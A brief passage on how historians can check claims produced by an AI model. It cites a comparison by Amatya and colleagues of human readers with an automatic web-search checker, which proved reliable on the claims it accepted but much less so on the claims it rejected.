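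Finally, the historian should trace each claim to a dated source rather than count websites. Failing to find a source doesn't prove that the model made the claim up. Amatya and colleagues compared two human readers with an automatic checker that searched the web. Where the readers agreed with each other, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.
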